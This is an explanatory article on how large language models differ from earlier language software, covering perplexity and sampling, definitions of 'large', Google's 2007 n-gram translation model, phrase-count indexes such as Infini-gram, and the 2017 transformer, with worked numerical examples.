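# Large language models: what sets them apart from earlier language software and from other generative AI

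## What a language model is and what "large" adds

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on a very large amount of text to predict, and therefore also write, more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs, and people use LLMs to translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. The name has no agreed definition. Some researchers reserve it for models that follow instructions typed in ordinary language. Others also count BERT, a 2018 Google model used mostly to label and compare texts, and at least one published definition includes tables of word counts.

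The "language model" half of the name is much less controversial. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM coined the term between 1975 and 1985. A speech recogniser often has to choose between word strings that sound alike, such as "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish", and a language model helps by giving the sensible string a higher probability.

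### Tokens, parameters and the probability of a sentence

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is a single token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Most English words take roughly one token each, because English makes up so much of the training text. Other languages need more tokens per word. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a twelve-word German title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of all tokens, before they train the model. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 entries, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). Because a vocabulary includes short fragments and single letters, a model can handle a word that never occurred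 in its training text.

A language model is a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens from a vocabulary and returns a probability for each token in that vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. The model's parameters are the numbers inside the function that training sets.

The probability of a whole sentence follows from these next-token probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, it is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

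$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a model small enough to check by hand. Its training text is 9,332 sentences from users of the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system from the last century that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The model is a bigram model, so it predicts each token from only the one before it. Its tokens are whole words, and its probabilities come from counting. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. The sentence "I want English food" requires five such probabilities, one for each word and one for the end of the sentence.

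| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 0.25 |
| "want" after "I" | 0.33 |
| "English" after "want" | 0.0011 |
| "food" after "English" | 0.5 |
| end of the sentence after "food" | 0.68 |

The product is 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000. Replacing "English" with "Chinese" changes the third and fourth numbers to 0.0065 and 0.52 and raises the product to 0.00019, six times as high. The product is higher because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, not because of grammar. The counts reflect both their requests and English word order.

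The collection contains 1,446 distinct words, so the bigram model's full table has about 2.1 million cells (1,446 × 1,446), most of them zero. These cells are the model's parameters. An LLM still follows the chain rule, but it replaces the table with a neural network, usually a transformer, whose parameters are not counts. The network can use tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier tokens, while the bigram model uses one. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

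Raw probability is a poor score for comparing models, because it shrinks with every token added to the text, however good the model is. An average per token solves this. The sentence probability is a product of N factors, so the suitable average is the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product. Inverting that mean gives perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text:

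$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1, \dots, w_N)^{-1/N}$$

For "I want English food", N is 5 because the end of the sentence counts as a token, and the perplexity is 0.000031 to the power −1/5, or about 8. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The perplexity of the Chinese version is about 5.6.

A toy example shows why this reading is right. In a language with only three words, "red", "blue" and "green", a model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A second model, which gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". The language still has three words, but a model that expects "red" can predict this text more easily.

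Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962. The one that used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and only if the test text was not in the training text. A lower perplexity usually goes with better translation or speech recognition, but does not guarantee it.

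The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its cross-entropy, which is the average over all tokens of the negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes minimising cross-entropy over a very large corpus (a body of text) as the standard objective of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. So pretraining an LLM means lowering its perplexity on its training text.

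### From scoring text to writing it

The process described so far only scores existing text. To generate text, a program uses the model to compute the probabilities of the next token, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program chooses a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", a number from 0.44 to 0.77 selects "the", and so on. If the number is 0.30, the program adds "all" to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities, with "the" at 0.77, and the program draws again. This procedure is called sampling. Models that write this way, with each token conditioned on those before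 it, are called autoregressive.

The chance that the program writes "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, which is also the probability that the model assigns to those two words when it scores them as a continuation. Sampling one token at a time therefore produces each text with the probability that the chain rule gives it. This works with any model that predicts the next token, even a poor one. Jurafsky and Martin sampled sentences from counting models of Shakespeare's works. The model without context produced incoherent strings of words. The one that looked back three words produced plausible Shakespeare, partly because it was copying. The words "It cannot be but so", for example, come straight from *King John*. The ability to generate text is thus, by itself, a weak test of whether something is an LLM.

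A program doesn't have to sample from the exact probabilities the model gives. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). It can apply a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. It can also use top-p sampling, which keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, "that" drops out of the example.

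Lin argues that people who call LLMs "the average of the internet" confuse the distribution a model has learned with the samples it produces under one choice of settings. Lin attributes bland prose largely to product decisions, such as a low temperature and cautious standing instructions. The argument is mathematically sound, but it does not show that any setting would make a given model's prose interesting.

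Lin also distinguishes an LLM from an LLM-based system. ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with an interface, filters, stored information and access to tools such as web search. When a chatbot looks something up, the model generates tokens that request a search, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Many abilities that people credit to LLMs belong to the whole system.

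### Generative AI and foundation models

A generative model produces new text, images or sound. A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". The two overlap in a language model, because it chooses each token by classification, with the tokens of its vocabulary as the labels. A loop runs the model repeatedly, adding one chosen token to the text each time.

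Jurafsky and Martin define "generative AI" as the use of computational models to generate text, code, speech and images. LLMs generate the text and code, and increasingly contribute to the speech and images. Generative AI and language models overlap, but neither category contains the other. An image generator can be generative AI without being a language model, and few people would apply that term to a language model that only ranks candidate transcripts in a speech recogniser. Nearly everything now called an LLM belongs to both categories.

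Bommasani and colleagues proposed the term "foundation model" in 2021 for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The model need not work with text or generate content, so the term also covers models for computer vision and protein data. The definition sets no minimum amount of training data. An LLM in the ordinary sense is a foundation model for language.

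### What "large" measures

Authors use "large" to mean different things. Jurafsky and Martin mean both many parameters and very large amounts of training text. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of LLM use across academic disciplines, says the word refers mainly to the number of parameters, but also to a scale at which models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) found that published cut-offs for how many parameters make a model "large" differ by a factor of a hundred. Liu treats "large language model" as a fixed term in which "large" need not describe the model's size.

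Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, offered a working definition of a large language model for others to adopt or amend. To meet it, a model must represent text and be able to generate it, be pretrained on a large corpus, and be used for transfer learning, which means applying what it learned in one setting to other tasks.

Rogers and Luccioni interpret the first criterion broadly. They accept that BERT generates text, in a "tortuous" way, by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. A model that also takes in images qualifies as long as it outputs text. Word2vec, a 2013 method that turns each word into a list of numbers, does not qualify despite its training corpus of over 100 billion tokens, because those lists do not produce text by themselves.

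For "large" they propose a threshold of a billion tokens of English training text, counted once however many times training passes over it. They acknowledge that any such number is arbitrary. Models that developers have deliberately shrunk best show why they count data instead of parameters. TinyBERT has only 4.4 million parameters, but its makers trained it to imitate the full BERT using the same 3.3 billion tokens of text. A parameter threshold could admit BERT and exclude TinyBERT, even though both were trained on the same text and some shrunken models perform about as well as their originals.

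The evidence on scale also doesn't favor parameters as the measure of size. Rogers and Luccioni point out that many of the best-known LLMs grew in parameters and training data at the same time, so their improvement does not show which kind of growth was responsible. Their argument rests on the view that an LLM models its training corpus, not language in general. If they are right, corpus size is the natural thing to measure.

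In ordinary cases it makes little difference whether size is measured by parameters or by training tokens. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best number of each grows roughly with the square root of the computation budget. A developer who follows that rule gets a model that is large by both measures. The measures can disagree in unusual cases, where the billion-token threshold is very permissive. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, more than 15,000 times the minimum. Rogers and Luccioni accept that a table of word-sequence counts from a corpus the size of Google Books would meet the threshold.

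The transfer criterion covers two main methods. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes its parameters. In prompting, a user simply gives the model a text to continue. Transfer within a single field is enough, so SciBERT and Galactica, which learned mainly from scientific papers, count. Unlike the others, this criterion depends partly on what people do with a model after training.

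Usage has since narrowed. *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations* (2025) notes that writers increasingly use "LLM" interchangeably with "generative language model", though the paper still counts BERT as an LLM. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues (2024) exclude BERT and its relatives because these models do not directly generate text. It also describes a view that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, qualifies as an LLM partly because of few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

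This narrowing came from a change in how people use language models. Jurafsky and Martin write that until about 2019, the usual way to solve a language problem was to label examples by hand and train a classifier on them, and each new problem needed its own labels. Prompting removed that step, and it relies only on next-token prediction. If the input asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added to the input, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so an answer is a probable continuation.

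This suggests a fourth criterion: a user can direct the model to a task by a prompt alone, with no change to its parameters. Rogers and Luccioni do not require it, since they treat prompting and fine-tuning as equally good routes to transfer. Yet it is probably what most people now have in mind when they deny that BERT is an LLM. Together with the other three, it gives four questions to ask of any system:

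1. Does it generate text?
2. Did its developers pretrain it on a very large, general body of text?
3. Do people reuse the one trained model for many tasks?
4. Can a user direct it by a prompt alone?

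## Google's 2007 translation model: word counts from two trillion tokens

The phrase "large language models" appeared in the title of a Google paper eleven years before BERT. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a model trained on up to two trillion tokens to help a computer translate. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained on only seven or eight times as much text. But the 2007 model was a table of up to 300 billion phrases with a count of how often each one occurred, and it contained no neural network.

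### Counting phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it. The bigram model of restaurant questions is an n-gram model with n = 2. Google counted phrases of up to five tokens, so its model predicted each word from the four before it.

Jurafsky and Martin apply the same counting to three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three sentences start with "I", and "am" follows two of the three uses of "I". "Sam" follows one of the two uses of "am", and one of the two uses of "Sam" ends a sentence. The probability of "I am Sam" is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9. Because "am" also ends a sentence in one of its two uses, "I am" gets a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/9, although it is not one of the three training sentences.

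Two trillion tokens are too many for one machine to count. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), a patent application with the same title as the paper, explains how to divide the work. Each machine counts the phrases in its own share of the text, and other machines add up the partial counts. If three machines hold "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose", their counts for "a" are 1, 1 and 2, and the total is 4. All phrases that begin with the same two words go to the same machine, which can then compute their probabilities without data from the others.

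### Unseen phrases and "Stupid Backoff"

The table has no entry for a phrase that never occurred in the training text. In the three-sentence example, only "green" ever follows "like", so "Sam" has a probability of zero after "like". That one zero makes the whole product zero for "I do not like Sam", even though the sentence is good English. More text is of limited help because there are so many possible phrases. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words and have a vocabulary of about 29,000, which allows 844 million two-word phrases. Even if he had never repeated a pair, 99.9% of the possible pairs would be missing.

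Smoothing methods take some probability from the phrases in the table and give it to the missing ones. The simplest method adds one to every count, which distorts the table badly. In the Berkeley restaurant data, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because each of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary receives an extra count after "want". Around 2000 the standard method was Kneser-Ney smoothing, which is more careful. Brants and colleagues used a cruder rule, which they named Stupid Backoff, because it takes little computation even on a very large corpus.

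A program that applies the rule looks up the whole phrase first. If the table contains it, the score is the usual ratio of counts. If not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter phrase and multiplies its score by a fixed penalty, 0.4:

$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})} & \text{if } \text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \dots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

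If the program gets down to a single word, the score is that word's share of the training text.

Suppose a trigram model of the three sentences has to score "Sam" after "not like". The table contains neither "not like Sam" nor "like Sam", so the program falls back on "Sam" alone, which accounts for 2 of the 14 words. With a penalty of 0.4 for each of the two steps back, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/14, or about 0.023, so the model treats the sentence as unlikely instead of impossible.

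After "not like", the word "green" still scores 1 and the other nine words in the vocabulary score 0.15 in total, so the scores add up to 1.15 and are not probabilities. A proper smoothing method would have lowered the score of "green" to make room for the others. By the usual definition, a language model's probabilities add up to 1, so with this rule Google's table was not strictly a language model, and nobody could compute a valid perplexity for it.

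The model's developers judged it by the quality of the translations it helped produce. The patent application describes ways to choose the penalty, such as searching for the value that gives the best translations of sample sentences or setting a separate penalty for each phrase length. On one sample, a formula gave 0.70 for the step from five tokens to four and 0.11 for the step from two tokens to one, but using 0.4 for every step still worked well. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training text grew, probably because a bigger table leaves fewer gaps for either method to fill.

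### One component of a translation system

Google's table could not translate anything by itself. It belonged to a statistical translation system, which looked for the most probable English sentence e given a French sentence f. By Bayes' rule, that is the sentence with the highest product of two probabilities:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \; P(e) \, P(f \mid e)$$

The language model supplied P(e), which measures how plausible a candidate is as English, regardless of the French. A separate translation model supplied P(f | e), which measures how well the candidate matches the French. Developers built the translation model from texts that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the United Nations. In one design that Brants and colleagues describe, it holds separate numbers for how often "hello" becomes "bonjour", how many French words an English word produces, and how far words move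 within the sentence. A third program, the decoder, searched for the candidate with the highest product of P(e) and P(f | e).

A 2011 lecture at the University of Maryland uses the Spanish sentence "vi la mesa pequeña" ("I saw the small table") as an example. If the other components propose both "the table small", which keeps the Spanish word order, and "the small table", the language model favors the second because it is far more common in English text.

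The decoder in the 2007 system used the table while it was assembling a translation. Other systems used a large language model only at the end, to re-rank a list of finished candidates. Even re-ranking takes many lookups. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) recall a re-ranking experiment that queried a Microsoft web service for language model probabilities and brought the service down several times.

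Such an assembly of parts was typical of language software at the time. Older programs had worked from rules that experts wrote by hand, and failed abruptly outside them. Rogers and Luccioni quote a 1981 description of such a system as "a plateau of competence" with steep edges. Statistical systems replaced many of the rules with numbers that programs estimated from data, but people still decided what to measure. The translation systems that Buck and colleagues started from had separate components for matching words across languages and for reordering them, plus a rule against moving words across punctuation. The Hindi system had its own method for transliterating unknown words. The German one also modelled grammatical categories such as noun and verb, which requires a program to label them.

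Most of these parts needed their own data. Monz (2011), in *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models*, built an Arabic-to-English system from about 11 million words of Arabic with their translations, and a Chinese-to-English system from a separate collection of similar size. Monz used a further set of translated sentences to set the weights of the components. The English language model, by contrast, used 630 million tokens, nearly all of them ordinary news text without translations. Because P(e) does not depend on the source language, one English table could serve both systems. Of all the parts, the language model most resembles a modern pretrained model.

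### Gains from more text

Developers usually measured translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how much a program's output overlaps with human translations of the same text. Monz reports that Brants and colleagues gained about 0.5 points each time they doubled the news text used to train the language model, and about 0.15 points for each doubling of general web text. At those rates, gaining one BLEU point takes four times as much news text or about a hundred times as much web text.

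Buck and colleagues later built a comparable table from public crawls of the web. They first removed duplicate lines, which eliminated about 80% of the English text. The line "Add to" alone had occurred 1.37 billion times. The remaining 975 billion tokens produced 500 billion distinct n-grams and a model of 5.6 terabytes. The new models raised the scores of five existing translation systems by 0.5 to 1.4 points. For English to Spanish, the researchers also varied the amount of web text:

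| Web text added | BLEU on 2012 test | BLEU on 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million lines | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 200 million lines | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 800 million lines | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 1.3 billion lines | 37.7 | 32.0 |

On the 2013 test, most of the gain came from the first 200 million lines. Scores on the 2012 test kept rising as more text was added, but Buck and colleagues warn that some test sentences may have been in the crawl, and the older test had more time to spread across the web. The kind of text also mattered. In French, a mixture of much smaller but cleaner collections predicted news articles slightly better than the web model.

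### A short window and no notion of similar words

Even with trillions of tokens, an n-gram model predicts the next word from only the few words before it. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a five-token model uses only "Pond is so beautifully" and loses "water", the strongest clue that the next word might be "blue". Lengthening the window makes the table grow almost exponentially. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes.

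The other weakness is that the table treats every word as an unrelated symbol. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) points out that n-gram models could not capture the analogy between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". Monz describes a real system that translated an Arabic phrase as "press statements of controversial" instead of "controversial press statements". The correct phrase did not appear in the news text used to build the system's language model. That text must have contained many other adjectives before nouns, but the counts for those phrases had no effect on this one. Neural networks, which later took over translation as well, avoid the problem by giving similar representations to words that occur in similar contexts.

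### The four questions

The model could generate text, as any next-token model can. A program would only have to rescale its scores to add up to 1 and sample from them. Google instead used the model to score text, and the decoder put the sentences together.

Google's developers pretrained the model on a very large, general body of text. Two trillion tokens is 2,000 times the minimum that Rogers and Luccioni propose for a large language model, and web pages are among the most general sources of text.

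*Do people reuse the one trained model for many tasks?* This is the hardest question to settle. Rogers and Luccioni count n-gram models built from enough text as large language models, but they do not test them separately against their own transfer criterion. The 2007 model arguably passes, because its counts only describe which words follow which, and a translation system used them for a different problem. The patent application also names speech recognition and optical character recognition as uses.

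Google's later practice suggests that the method transferred better than the 2007 table of word counts did. For voice search, a team that included Brants and Xu, two of the 2007 authors, built a language model from the queries people typed into google.com. *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search* also reports that results depended strongly on the national variety of English. This agrees with Jurafsky and Martin's advice to train n-gram models on the same genre as the task, such as legal documents for a legal translator. The 2007 model therefore meets the transfer criterion only if serving as a component in another system counts as transfer, in which case a list of word frequencies would meet it too.

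A user cannot direct the model by a prompt alone. Only the last four tokens affect the choice of the next one, so most of an instruction would fall outside that window. The model also has no way to connect an instruction with a paraphrase of it.

### What phrase counts are for now

Infini-gram shows that a longer window would not have been enough to change that last answer. The program counts phrases of any length without a table of counts. It stores the text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". All occurrences of a phrase form one block in this list, so the program finds where that block starts and ends and subtracts to get the count. Two neighbouring entries begin with "ana", so it occurs twice. Liu and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens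 in about two days on one 128-core server, and the program takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase. With three other collections, their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens.

To predict the next token, Infini-gram finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in its corpus and checks what came next. Liu and colleagues tested this on 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched, it did so in more than 75% of cases. It was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" once given the first letters, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. It still depends on exact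 matches, so it cannot follow an instruction unless its corpus already contains the answer word for word.

Its predictions still differ enough from a neural model's to be useful. When Liu and colleagues mixed them with the predictions of neural models as large as Llama 2 70B, perplexity fell by up to 73%.

These indexes are now mainly used to examine the training text of LLMs. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) lists uses such as removing duplicate passages, checking for test questions that have slipped into training data, and tracing a model's output to its sources. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a thesis by the lead developer of Infini-gram, describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long word-for-word matches between an LLM's answer and its full training data in real time.

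Cost has been the main obstacle. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), storing an index of the whole internet with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month. Infini-gram mini, a compressed version, needs a twelfth of the storage, and its developers have used it to index 83 terabytes of text. Indexing has also become faster. Khan's program indexed 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes on a server with one graphics processor.

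*SoftMatcha 2*, from 2026, represents words as vectors, so a search of 1.4 trillion tokens returns phrases with similar words as well as exact matches. Its developers used it to search training data for test questions, which an exact search can miss if they are slightly reworded.

Small n-gram models can also help check benchmarks. If a model that only counts short phrases can pick the right answers, the questions contain surface clues that have little to do with the skill under test. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found moderate evidence that LLMs from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on benchmark questions that simple n-gram models answered correctly than on the rest.

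## The 2017 transformer: a translation network trained for one task

Most LLMs use the transformer, a neural network design that eight researchers working at Google published in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They built it to translate English into German and French. Each model learned only from sentences paired with their translations and could translate in one direction between two languages. Today's LLMs have much the same internal structure, so the 2017 models help show how much of an LLM's ability comes from its design and how much from its training.

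### Word vectors and recurrent networks

Neural networks had overcome the two main weaknesses of phrase tables before 2017. One was that a table treats every word as an unrelated symbol. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a language model that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) and feeds the vectors of the last few words into a network that predicts the next word. Training adjusts the vectors along with the network's other parameters. If "cats" and "dogs" occur among the same words, the network predicts better when their vectors are similar, so training moves them closer together. A model trained on many sentences about cats can then give sensible probabilities to new sentences about dogs.

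Word2vec, published in 2013, greatly reduced the computation needed to learn word vectors. Its network is trained only to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. The differences between the resulting vectors often carry meaning. For example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank.

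The other weakness of phrase tables was their short window. A recurrent neural network has no fixed window, because it reads tokens in order and updates a hidden state, a vector that summarises everything so far. It computes each state from the previous state and the current token. By 2014 researchers were translating with two such networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation, starting from the encoder's last state.

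That single state had to hold the whole sentence, however long it was. Bahdanau and colleagues removed this bottleneck in 2014 with a mechanism called attention. As *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains, their decoder weights every input word at each step by its relevance to the next output word, then uses the weighted sum of all the encoder's states.

Recurrent networks were still slow to train because they process tokens one at a time, while graphics processors are fast mainly when they can do many calculations at once. Information from the first token of a sentence can also be lost during the 49 updates before it can affect the 50th. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention mechanism.

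### Self-attention with three tokens

In self-attention, each token's vector becomes a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the same text. The network first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose entries are parameters that training sets. The results are three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key shows how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value is what the second token contributes to the mixture. In the paper's notation:

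$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, containing the queries, keys and values, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in each key.

In the text "Anna hurt herself", the query for "herself" might be (1, 1, 0, 2). The numbers in the table are invented. Each key has four entries, so the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>* is 2.

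| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The third column is the dot product of the query and the key, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For "Anna" this is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2, or 4. Dividing each dot product by 2 gives the scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each of these by their total, 11.11.

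The new vector for "herself" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5), or (7.1, 2.9). Most of its information comes from "Anna". The same calculation would give "bank" different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about money.

The division matters because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d<sub>k</sub>*. The paper's keys have 64 entries, so scores of 8 or −8 would be common. Without the division, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With longer vectors, nearly all the weight would go to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls because small changes to the parameters hardly alter the output.

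The network computes the new vectors for all the tokens at once, as one matrix multiplication, so the first token can influence the 50th in a single step. For a sentence of *n* tokens with vectors of *d* entries, a self-attention layer needs on the order of *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 50 tokens and the paper's 512 entries, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The counts are equal at 512 tokens. Beyond that length self-attention needs more operations, but it can still do them in parallel.

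Each layer of the paper's main model has eight attention heads, which run the calculation in parallel with different matrices and so can pick up different relations between words. In one trained model, two heads linked "its" to the words it might refer to, and several others connected "making" with "more difficult" later in the sentence. A model with only one head scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting.

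Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three vectors in a different order. The transformer therefore adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Position vectors learned during training worked almost equally well.

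### The encoder and the decoder

The transformer keeps the division into an encoder and a decoder. In each of the encoder's six layers, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-step network processes each token separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, so "herself" keeps its own meaning when it takes in information about Anna. The encoder reads the whole English sentence at once, and the words on both sides of a token affect its vector.

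The decoder also has six layers and writes the German or French sentence one token at a time. It is one half of a neural network, unlike the decoder in Google's 2007 translation system, which was a search program. A mask in its self-attention prevents each token from using later ones. If "hurt" had scores of 1, 1 and 3 for "Anna", "hurt" and "herself", the mask would replace the 3 with minus infinity, and the weights would become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. During training the decoder receives the complete correct translation as input, so without the mask it could copy the next word.

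Each decoder layer also contains a second attention step, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. This connects the German words written so far to the English sentence. A final step turns the decoder's last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a source sentence *x* and a translation *y*, the model computes:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

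The transformer uses the chain rule for language models with one extra condition, the source sentence. It learns together how plausible the English is and how well it matches the French, while Google's 2007 system needed separate models for each.

Vaswani and colleagues used beam search to choose a translation. At each step, it kept the four most promising partial translations and extended all of them, instead of committing to one token at a time.

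Most of today's LLMs, including the GPT and Llama families, use only the decoder, without its attention to an encoder. The prompt and its answer form a single text, and masked self-attention runs over all of it. BERT uses only the encoder.

### Data, size and scores

The English–German model was trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English–French model on 36 million. The base version had 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The big version trained for three and a half days and had 213 million parameters, about 1/1,900 as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

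Vaswani and colleagues tested both versions on news articles from the 2014 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest. The main competitors were Google's recurrent system, GNMT, and a convolutional network called ConvS2S, which processes neighbouring words in small groups. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training compute, English–German (FLOP) |
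|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In English-to-German translation, the base model beat the best earlier ensemble with less than a twentieth of the training computation. The English-to-French result is less clear because the paper gives the big model's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, and the lower score would put it just behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

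Larger versions usually did better. On a separate set of German test sentences, a two-layer version with 36 million parameters had a BLEU score of 23.7, the base model 25.8 and the big model 26.4. However, an eight-layer version with 80 million parameters scored 25.5, slightly below the smaller base model. Perplexity was an imperfect guide to translation quality. The developers used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a tenth of the probability for tokens other than the correct one. This worsened the base model's perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but raised its BLEU score from 25.3 to 25.8.

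### What the 2017 model lacks

The transformer generates text, so it meets the first of the four criteria for an LLM. It fails the second, pretraining on a very large and general body of text, mainly because its training had no general first stage. All of the text consisted of sentences paired with their translations, and the model trained on them for the same task it would later perform. The French data was nearly large enough. If a sentence averages 25 words, the English half comes to about 900 million words, close to the billion tokens that Rogers and Luccioni set as a minimum. The German data comes to about a ninth of that minimum.

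Nobody reused one trained model for another task either. When the developers tried the transformer on constituency parsing, which means marking how the words of a sentence group into phrases, they trained a new four-layer network with a new vocabulary and used none of the translation model's parameters. Trained on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the network scored 91.3 out of 100. A version trained on 17 million additional sentences scored 92.7, while the best earlier parser had scored 93.3. This was a strong result with little tuning, and it showed that the design works for problems other than translation.

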